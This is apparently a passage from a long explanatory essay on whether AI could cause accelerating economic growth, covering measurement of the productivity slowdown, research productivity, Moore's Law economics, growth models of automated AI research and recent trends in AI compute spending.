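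Several economists have looked for an increase in measurement error that could explain the productivity slowdown of the mid-2000s. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf concluded in 2016 that statisticians had been mismeasuring computers and software for decades, and that the errors were at least as large before the slowdown as after it. Chad Syverson (2017) calculated that the slowdown was reducing US output by about $3 trillion a year. Estimates of the unmeasured benefits of the internet were far smaller. The slowdown had also affected dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology.

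In 2019, Klenow, Philippe Aghion and other colleagues studied products that disappear when a better one replaces them. Statisticians often treat such a replacement as if the old product had merely changed price. This method misses about half a percentage point of growth a year, but they found that the error had not grown enough to explain the slowdown.

### Signs of an approaching singularity

After writing about Kurzweil's forecast, Arnold Kling asked his blog's readers how anyone would know that much faster growth was coming until it had almost arrived (Econlib 2005). Nordhaus proposed an answer in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (first released in 2015, published in 2021). He imagined an economy in which computing equipment keeps improving by 10 percent a year and can substitute fairly easily for workers. As the equipment gets cheaper, businesses use more of it, and its share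 of total income rises. The whole economy's growth rate then rises towards that of computing, even though innovation never speeds up.

Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity from this model. Machines should be replacing labour easily, productivity growth should be rising, and owners of capital should be receiving a larger share of income. Capital should also be growing relative to output, information technology should make up more of that capital, and official statistics should be missing more and more growth. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the evidence contradicted four of the six. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, and the forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?* reports this as not before 2100.

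These tests are useful because the signs could appear decades before growth became explosive. But they apply to only one route to a singularity, in which machines gradually replace workers. A sudden breakthrough in AI research might produce few early signs in national accounts.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the list and extends it to twelve indicators. In July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated six indicators as neutral, including growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity. Four showed mild evidence of transformation, including electricity generation and the share of information equipment in all business equipment. Two showed strong evidence, namely capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

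Both strong indicators had been rising long before the current AI boom. The Stanford researchers compare recent data with the trend's level in 2010 and deliberately count the steady continuation of an old trend as evidence. This makes sense if the transformation is slow and began decades ago, but it does not show that anything changed when companies started selling large language models.

### More researchers for the same growth

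The economist Barkley Rosser commented on Kling's blog that Kurzweil might have been right that inventions were multiplying, even though incomes were not. Patents had been rising for decades while productivity growth had barely changed, which would fit diminishing returns to research.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so that rising salaries are not counted as more research effort.

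The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. By 2014, companies were using 18 times more research effort than in 1971 to achieve the same growth, so research productivity had fallen to one-eighteenth of its original level. The table gives estimates for four cases.

| What improved | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
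|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| New types of drug approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The figure for corn counts only research on better seeds, and broader measures give a smaller decline. Research productivity for drugs fell elevenfold by 2007, then partly recovered. Bloom and colleagues also measured the years of life saved by research on cancer and heart disease. For cancer as a whole, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so productivity does not decline from the start in every field.

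"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates that research effort across the US economy has to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady. That requires an increase of about 5.5 percent a year, roughly twice the recent growth rate of research spending in the OECD. On these figures, we should expect growth to slow gradually, even though companies and governments are spending more on research than ever.

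One objection is to measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor meant adding about 2,300 transistors, whereas doubling that of a modern chip means adding tens of billions. Measured by transistors added, each researcher has become far more productive. But a chip's usefulness does not rise in proportion to the number of transistors added, and economists also measure income growth in percentages. Anyone who expects steady percentage growth to continue has to account for the number of researchers it requires.

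Critics have a stronger case against the figure for the whole economy. The writer Alexey Guzey argued in 2021 that total factor productivity is a poor measure of innovation because it also changes with recessions, regulation and how well businesses are run. Bloom and colleagues looked at individual products partly for this reason. They also wanted to know whether researchers seemed less productive only because they were working on a growing variety of products. Research productivity also fell within chips, crops and drugs, which suggests that growing variety is not the only reason.

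Studying only established products might make progress look harder than it is, since the easiest progress often comes in new fields. Bloom and colleagues tried to capture new products by following individual companies, and found that research productivity fell at most of those too. This test would miss a field too new to have produced many sales.

Research productivity may also fall for reasons other than a shortage of discoveries left to make. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They suggested that regulators had become more cautious, companies had hired too many people, and each new drug had to outperform a growing stock of cheap old ones. Better rules or management might reverse some of the decline.

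### How Moore's Law paid for itself

Moore's Law began as an observation about costs. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a chip should have to make each component as cheap as possible. With too few, the cost of packaging and testing the chip is divided among only a few components. With too many, more chips contain a fatal defect. Moore saw that the most economical number had been doubling every year and predicted that it would do so for another decade. In 1975 he changed the predicted doubling time to two years.

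A transistor count that doubles every two years is growing only exponentially. But for several decades, smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, so computing performance per dollar improved faster than it would have from rising transistor counts alone.

The American semiconductor industry began publishing a joint road map in 1992, and it became international later in the decade. It set out how small transistors should be up to 15 years ahead and identified the technical problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. The road map helped by giving suppliers a shared deadline. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software, all from different companies, and a supplier has no customers if it is ready two years early and misses the generation if it is two years late.

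Moore later described his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the history of the 1990s supports him. Companies tried to beat the published dates, and the time between chip generations fell from three years to two. The economist Dale Jorgenson traced much of the American productivity revival after 1995 to this change, because it made computer prices fall faster. A shared expectation may therefore have briefly raised US economic growth.

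However, physical limits kept chipmakers from meeting some of their expectations. Intel introduced its Pentium 4 processors in 2000 and designed them to reach 10 gigahertz eventually, but the chips overheated and Intel gave up at just under 4 gigahertz. Even today's fastest processors run at only about 6 gigahertz. Intel's 10-nanometre generation, planned for around 2016, did not reach customers in large numbers until 2019.

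Kurzweil expected flat transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a new method of computing to replace them, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. Chipmakers have instead kept improving chips by redesigning the transistor and stacking components, at rising expense.

Under Rock's Law, a rule of thumb named after the venture capitalist Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. An advanced factory cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s and can now cost more than $20 billion. For a long time the industry could afford this. At the 17 percent annual revenue growth that Kurzweil reported, sales double about every four and a half years, nearly as fast as factory costs. But worldwide chip sales then took about 19 years to double, from about $204 billion in 2000 to $412 billion in 2019, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. About 25 companies could make the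 most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can.

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth explained how slower improvement and slower sales can reinforce each other. For decades, processors had benefited from the economic loop that Kurzweil described, in which sales of one generation paid for the development of the next. Because almost everyone used the same kind of processor, a bank that bought new computers also helped fund improvements to the computers scientists used. When improvement slowed, customers had less reason to replace their computers, so manufacturers had less money to spend on improvement.

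Slower progress in ordinary processors also encouraged some customers to stop using them. Suppose a specialised chip does one job ten times as fast as an ordinary processor. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, they will catch up in less than seven years, and the specialised chip may never pay for itself. If they improve by only 8 percent a year, they will take 30 years to catch up. Customers with large, repetitive tasks therefore switched to specialised chips and moved their spending away from the processors that everyone else still used.

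Researchers disagree about how sharply progress in processors slowed. Official US figures showed processor prices, adjusted for quality, falling by less than 10 percent a year around 2010. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that Intel had stopped cutting the price of old models when it introduced better ones, which caused the official method to understate the decline. Their own index fell by more than 40 percent a year. Kurzweil's complaint about statistics was largely right in this case, though processors are too small a part of the economy for the correction to bring overall growth anywhere near his forecast.

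The cycle that Thompson and Spanuth describe continues, but it has split between different kinds of chips. Sales of graphics processors for video games, and later for AI, paid for rapid improvement in those chips. Hospital records systems and shop tills gain little from this improvement because most of their software cannot run on graphics processors.

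## When would technology's earnings make technology accelerate?

For decades, sales of each generation of processors paid for the development of the next. Progress was fast but exponential at best, and it later slowed. Economists use growth models to explain why a loop like this usually settles into steady growth, and what would have to change for it to accelerate.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

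The starting point is the American economist Paul Romer's 1990 argument about ideas that many people can use at once. Only one bakery can use an oven at a time, but any number can use the same recipe, so economists call the recipe nonrival. A baker who wants to double production needs a second oven, a second assistant and twice the flour, but can reuse the recipe. If the baker doubles these inputs and also finds a better recipe, production more than doubles.

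A standard equation for a whole economy's output, Y, is Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α is about one-third. Doubling K and L doubles Y, and doubling A as well quadruples it.

In Romer's model, each researcher raises technology by a fixed percentage a year. A constant number of researchers therefore produces steady exponential growth, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. But in the twentieth century, research effort grew enormously and productivity growth did not rise with it.

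### Duplication and diminishing returns

Charles Jones, an economist now at Stanford, changed Romer's equation in 1995 to fit this history. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes Jones's version as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where L now counts only researchers and δ measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplication. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done, because they repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is above zero, represents diminishing returns to research.

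Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as technology improves. Steady growth requires ever more researchers. In the long run, technology's growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers.

The ratio β/λ, written here as d, measures diminishing returns. It is the percentage by which research effort must grow, for each 1 percent improvement in technology, to keep the growth rate from falling. Based on estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, d is about 3.1 for the US economy as a whole but only about 0.2 for chips. The value for chips is low because the increase in research effort was small relative to the improvement in technology. Over 43 years, research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18, so effort had to rise 18-fold, while transistor counts doubled about every two years and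 so multiplied roughly three million times.

In Jones's model, exponential growth lasts only while the number of researchers grows. Since the population loop that Kremer described broke down, nothing has made the supply of researchers grow automatically with income.

### Machines that do research

Unlike people, machines multiply when income rises, because a richer economy can buy more of them. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the consequences in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of this research, give a compact version with a fixed population:

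Y ∝ A K^α and growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) K^ξ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and ξ measures how much machines contribute to research. If people save a constant share of their income, capital grows in line with output, so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second expression makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A raised to the power ξ/(1−α) − β. Growth is hyperbolic if

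ξ/(1−α) > β

The left side is the strength of the loop in which technology raises income, income pays for machines, and machines improve technology. The right side is the drag from diminishing returns.

At today's values, the drag is far stronger. Even if machines took over research completely, so that ξ was 1, the left side would be only 1.5 with α still at one-third. That is less than half of 3.1. To reach 3.1, machines would also have to take over much of ordinary production, raising α to about 0.68.

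Automated research would still speed up technology's growth, but not enough to produce a singularity. With d at about 3, Trammell and Korinek calculate that technology's long-run growth rate would rise from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate. If population grows by 1 percent a year, that is a rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

Progress could be much faster during the transition than in the long run. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Suddenly adding that many researchers could bring years of rapid progress before diminishing returns slowed it, and in those years the researchers might produce machines that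 could do everything else.

### The explosion condition

An economy-wide average hides large differences between technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) presents a model in which several kinds of research feed into one another.

In their model, AI systems work alongside people, and the economy can accumulate this AI labour. Its quantity depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much money goes into chips. Doubling any one of these doubles the amount of AI labour. With their calibration, the condition for explosive growth can be written as

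a_S/d_S + a_C/d_C + a_G/(w × d_G) + a_P > 1

Each a is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over, from 0 to 1. The letter S stands for research on AI software, C for research on chips, G for research in the rest of the economy, and P for the production of goods and services. Each d measures diminishing returns in the corresponding kind of research, as before. The letter w is labour's share of national income, about two-thirds. It appears because people invest some of the extra income from better technology in more capital, so a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/w percent, or about 1.5 percent.

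To see why the threshold is 1, suppose the amount of AI labour doubles. Technology can then improve by some amount before research becomes hard enough to offset the extra effort. Growth speeds up if that improvement would itself more than double AI labour, because effort then stays ahead of difficulty, and slows if AI labour would less than double.

The table uses Davidson and colleagues' values for d. The last column shows what happens when AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere.

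| Where AI takes over tasks | d | Contribution if AI does every task | Contribution if AI does 13.4% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| Other research | 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Production | none | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Total | | 7.48 | 1.00 |

Automating about 13 percent of all tasks is therefore enough to reach the threshold. If AI worked only on software and chip research, it would have to do 17 percent, or about one-sixth, of the tasks there, since one-sixth of 6 is 1. The last few points of automation matter most. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues of their paper, reports that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. Another 5 points would remove the ceiling.

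The first two terms of the condition represent the technological loop, in which better software and chips directly increase the AI labour available for research. The last two represent the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and more research. With these values, the technological loop contributes 6 of the possible 7.48 points. The economic loop contributes about 1.5, so on its own it would cross the threshold only after AI had automated about two-thirds of production and of research outside computing.

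In the model, income helps, but most of the potential for acceleration comes from chips being unusually easy to improve. This counts against the claim that earnings drive the runaway. The economic loop still matters near the threshold, where a small addition can determine whether technology accelerates.

In software, that addition might need to be only small. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If d equals 1, keeping up the pace also takes twice the effort, so the two effects cancel and fully automated software research grows exponentially, on the boundary between a rising and a falling growth rate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research organisation where Davidson works, cites a range that amounts to a d between about 0.3 and 2.5, so software could be on either side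 of that boundary.

A singularity can still be decades away after the threshold is crossed. If we consider software alone, ignore duplication, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes one year, then with a d of 0.98 each later doubling takes only 1.4 percent less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity after 73 years. With a d of 0.8, it reaches infinity in less than eight years.

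Davidson and colleagues simulated a case in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. This brings the total in the condition to about 1.32, well above the threshold, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. They call the calculation illustrative, and it leaves out bottlenecks, which are tasks that hold back everything else because machines cannot yet do them.

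The low threshold also depends heavily on the figure for chips, which is based on the history of Moore's Law. Trammell and Korinek point out that the figure is accurate only if chipmakers did not benefit from advances in other industries. Forethought lowers its own estimate because the easiest improvements are gone and experts think current chip technology is approaching physical limits. If d for chips were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold would rise from 13 to 20 percent of tasks. If chips were no easier to improve than software, the threshold would be 29 percent.

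### Why automating production is not enough

If AI and robots did all the work of producing goods and services while people continued to do the research, a_P in the explosion condition would be 1 and every other a would be zero. The total would equal the threshold of 1 but could not exceed it.

Machines that build more machines multiply at a constant percentage rate. If 100 robots can build 20 more in a year, 200 robots can build 40 more. The rate rises only if someone also improves the robots. Trammell and Korinek show that if human researchers keep improving them at a constant percentage rate, output follows a double exponential, which still falls short of a singularity.

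Even without a singularity, the economy would look very different. Trammell and Korinek consider the objection that natural resources would stop such growth, and describe a case in which land and other resources earn 5 percent of income and cannot increase. Every 1 percent of technological progress then supports 20 percent growth in output, compared with about 1.5 percent today. This growth is still exponential rather than hyperbolic, but the difference might matter little to people living through it.

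Hanson argued that human impatience limits investment and so keeps growth slow. Impatience limits growth less when machines can replace workers, because the return on investment then stays high however much capital people accumulate. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people weigh the present against the future, saving would not fall fast enough to stop output from growing faster than any exponential.

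Profit could also bring about full automation without any breakthrough in AI. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs ten times as much to run as a worker earns. If wages grow by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost stays the same, the robot becomes cheaper than the worker after about 116 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if such machines are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. This form of economic momentum is slow, and it depends on wages continuing to rise.

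### Weak links

Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent depends on the generous assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. Making even one task infinitely productive would then make total output infinite. This is hard to believe, because a hospital with unlimited bookkeeping, for example, still could not perform unlimited surgery.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that tasks are harder to substitute. Its main value for σ is 0.3, which makes every task a weak link that can hold back all the others. If a job takes 100 hours and AI does 2 of those hours' work instantly, people still have to do the other 98, so output per hour rises by only about 2 percent. The model gives exactly this result when σ is 0.5.

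More generally, if AI became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti put the share of cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, at about one-third.

| σ | Rise in GDP from infinitely productive software | Rise in GDP from infinitely productive cognitive work |
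|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

These are one-off gains with everything else held fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulated the full feedback loop, in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is just 13 percent higher than on the old trend.

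In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 if people can automate every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve at those tasks. These figures come from a preliminary draft from March 2026.

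In the version of the simulations based on American business, the path that ends in an explosion and the path that ends in near-stagnation are indistinguishable for 75 years, so early growth might be little help in predicting later growth.

Jones and Tonetti support their emphasis on automation with a historical estimate. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Weak links soon limit what better machines can add on the same tasks, so most of the gain came from moving machines into new tasks. Nobody had recorded which tasks businesses automated and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it. In their main results, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but this minimum falls to 0.1 points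 when Jones and Tonetti halve the estimated rate of automation.

Charles Jones gives an example of a weak link in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a grid of numbers) extremely fast, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such links.

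The same logic applies inside a laboratory. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks that each take people a month, and AI does eight of them ten times faster. The project then takes 2.8 months instead of 10. Making the AI a hundred times faster would shorten it only to 2.1 months, while having the original AI do a ninth task would shorten it to 1.9. For research with slow experiments, such as clinical trials, extra intelligence may therefore add little until someone speeds up the experiments.

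Some writers expect faster acceleration. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Charles Jones, Bayesian Investor notes that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that rapid growth came more easily than they expected in GATE, a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI.

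Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important. In their reply, they describe how weak links would dampen an explosion. As AI workers become plentiful, each additional one adds less, because output depends more and more on the tasks that only people can do. In the explosion condition, the contribution from each automated sector shrinks even though AI still does the same share of its tasks. But they show that if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, it can offset this drag, and growth can still explode. (Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, but did this research while he was at the University of Virginia.)

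The reply is sound, and Jones and Tonetti's own history supports it, since spreading machines to new tasks produced most past growth. But it changes what the 13 percent means. With weak links, no single level of automation can set off a self-sustaining explosion. Automation has to keep advancing, and the hardest tasks come last. Whether it would advance quickly enough depends on engineering and adoption, which neither model covers.

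### Too many researchers at once

Growth models usually let extra researchers speed up progress without limit. Because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number may raise the pace by only 50 percent, but each further doubling raises it by another 50 percent. Philip Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this cannot be right.

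He imagines a factory where robots build robots. Adding more of today's engineers, no matter how many, would not double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. Someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, in that order and usually several times. AI research has the same problem. Much of the computation in training a model has to wait for earlier computation, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make any one experiment finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results.

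Better tools can raise the limit. A good simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes in parallel, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more computing power. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. Whether technology accelerates depends on how fast these tools improve.

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automated research might raise the growth rate once but not make it keep rising.

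Past data may not show which of these applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than an inability to use more of them, so the limit would rarely have been visible. He suggests giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

AI researchers may also be easier to use in large numbers than people. They can share code and results without years of training, and a laboratory can copy its best one. Bloom and colleagues' estimates may overstate diminishing returns because average ability fell as more people went into research. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Ekerdt and Wu in which correcting for this lowers d for the whole economy from about 3 to about 1.7. But copies tend to share the same blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics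 more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell and Korinek suggest that progress could also depend on learning by doing, meaning information that comes only from using technology in the real economy and that extra researchers cannot supply. Language models improved rapidly partly because their developers could use text already on the internet. If further progress requires records of how people do their jobs, even a vast number of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the economy to generate those records. Commercial use would then provide research with data as well as money.

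### Profits that do not last long enough

Faster invention could also reduce the profits that pay for it. An inventor earns high profits only until someone else comes up with something better, a process economists call creative destruction.

Suppose a new product costs $1 billion to develop and earns $250 million a year. The company needs four years of sales to recover its money, so it won't develop the product if it expects a rival to replace it after three. In models built on this idea, companies invest until inventions arrive as fast as they can while still recovering their costs, and more research capacity does not change that limit. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion and the two Joneses in which automating part of the research process even slows growth. In that model, developing a technology takes two stages, and AI speeds up one of them. This shortens the time in which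 a company can profit from success in the other stage, so companies invest less in that stage.

The profit motive itself holds back acceleration when products become obsolete too soon to recover their development costs, which directly challenges the idea of economic momentum. This challenge is weaker if research becomes much cheaper. A product that costs $100 million to develop and still earns $250 million a year pays for itself in about five months. However, development costs would have to keep falling as product lifetimes shortened, or the limit would return. Governments could also keep paying for research that companies no longer found profitable, but the acceleration would then depend on politics as well as markets.

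### How short can the loop become?

In most explosion models, growth is continuous, and every improvement immediately helps produce the next. Ord asks what happens when each round of improvement takes time, as it does when a company has to train a new AI model before using it for research.

He first shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without leading to a singularity. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, technology's percentage growth rate rises forever, but technology grows only as a double exponential. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred this equation to hyperbolic ones because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. In continuous models, equations like this fall in a very narrow range between those that produce exponential growth and those that produce a singularity.

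The zone becomes much wider when the loop takes time. If each cycle lasts a year, only ten cycles fit into ten years, and ten finite improvements cannot make technology infinite, however large they are. A singularity requires infinitely many cycles in a finite period, so the time per cycle must shrink towards zero fast enough. Infinitely many cycles fit into 2 years if they last 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If they instead last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit, which rules out a singularity at any date.

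Ord proves that it is necessary and sufficient for the cycle times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an unlimited one. The second condition is easy to meet because improvements can stay the same size or even shrink slowly, but the first is very hard because no increase in their size can compensate for a cycle that stops getting shorter.

He illustrates this with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on computers and design faster ones. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because somebody has to manufacture the chips, the computers are only 32 times as fast after four years, and from then on their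 speed increases 16-fold every year. There is no longer a singularity, but progress is still faster than anything in the history of computing.

Ord thinks growth could plausibly follow roughly this path: AI first speeds it up by shortening the research cycle, it settles into a new and much faster exponential as the cycle gets close to its minimum length, and it finally levels off as the technology approaches some limit. If so, the six-year singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation might mark the time by which growth becomes extremely fast, and the equations would stop applying before the curve went vertical.

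Rising growth rates would not settle whether a singularity is coming either. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on indefinitely, it would never reach infinity, though many people would take the first few months for the start of a hyperbola. A singularity depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a short stretch can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Ord suggests that AI companies should report how long their research cycles take.

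What the curve measures also matters. Ord notes that Davidson and colleagues track how efficiently AI uses computing power, so the explosion they describe is in the amount of AI labour, and they do not explicitly account for how AI's intelligence grows. Even with unlimited computing power, AI might be poor at tasks where nobody can easily check whether an answer is good.

Progress can be rapid and dangerous even if it isn't accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress without any change in the shape of the progress curve.

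Cycle times matter most for the economic loop. An AI system can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but Ord expects such small loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Earnings also take time to become equipment, because companies have to find customers, collect revenue and build data centres and factories. Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest that software research alone would only reach the threshold of an explosion. Crossing it would depend on chips or money, whose cycles are the slowest to shorten.

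## How much of AI's progress has been bought with spending?

AI developers spend more on compute, the computing power used to build or run AI systems, than on anything else. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute (reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI*, 2026). Compute made up between 57 and 70 percent of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

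A developer turns this money into a better model in several steps. Its researchers test ideas for designs and training methods, usually on small models. The developer then uses the ideas that work in one large training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal settings until it predicts text well. Further training on specialised data, some of it written by paid experts, teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Every step costs money, but researchers also find ways to get better results from the same chips. If they would have found these improvements without rising budgets, spending explains less of the progress.

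### What more compute buys

Developers can predict fairly well how a larger training run will turn out. They measure a model's loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and model size. The pattern held over a millionfold range, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Researchers call such a relationship a scaling law. For compute, C, it has the form

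loss = L₀ + k / C^b

where L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable, and k and b are constants. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured b at 0.093. With that value, ten times as much compute removes only 19 percent of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much.

Small reductions in loss have still brought large gains in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each additional point requires about 17 percent more training compute, so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

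METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the tasks take people. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that doubling training compute without changing the methods makes the time horizon about 37 percent longer.

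### How fast the inputs have grown

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast each input to AI research has been growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running series of short analyses, has newer figures for chips and spending. In the table, 4× means a quantity quadruples every year.

| Input | Growth a year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4–5× | since 2010 | Cunningham and colleagues |
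| Training compute of the most advanced language models | 5× | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 3.3× | earlier 2026 estimate | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 2.6× | one year, estimated in November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2–3× | 2023–2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |
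| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 2023–2026 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | up to 2026 | Epoch AI |

The figures for training compute rest mostly on older models, because little information has come out since 2024. Headcounts cover all employees, and the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast their research budgets have grown. Compute spending is the nearest substitute, though it includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

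Chip supply is growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Growth may have slowed further during that time, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of July. If new sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at about the same rate. Its latest growth rate, 2.6-fold a year, is already close to that.

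Some of the growth in computing power comes from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If the computing power sold grew 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must have grown about 1.7-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, gives a similar split. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in the leading machines and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year.

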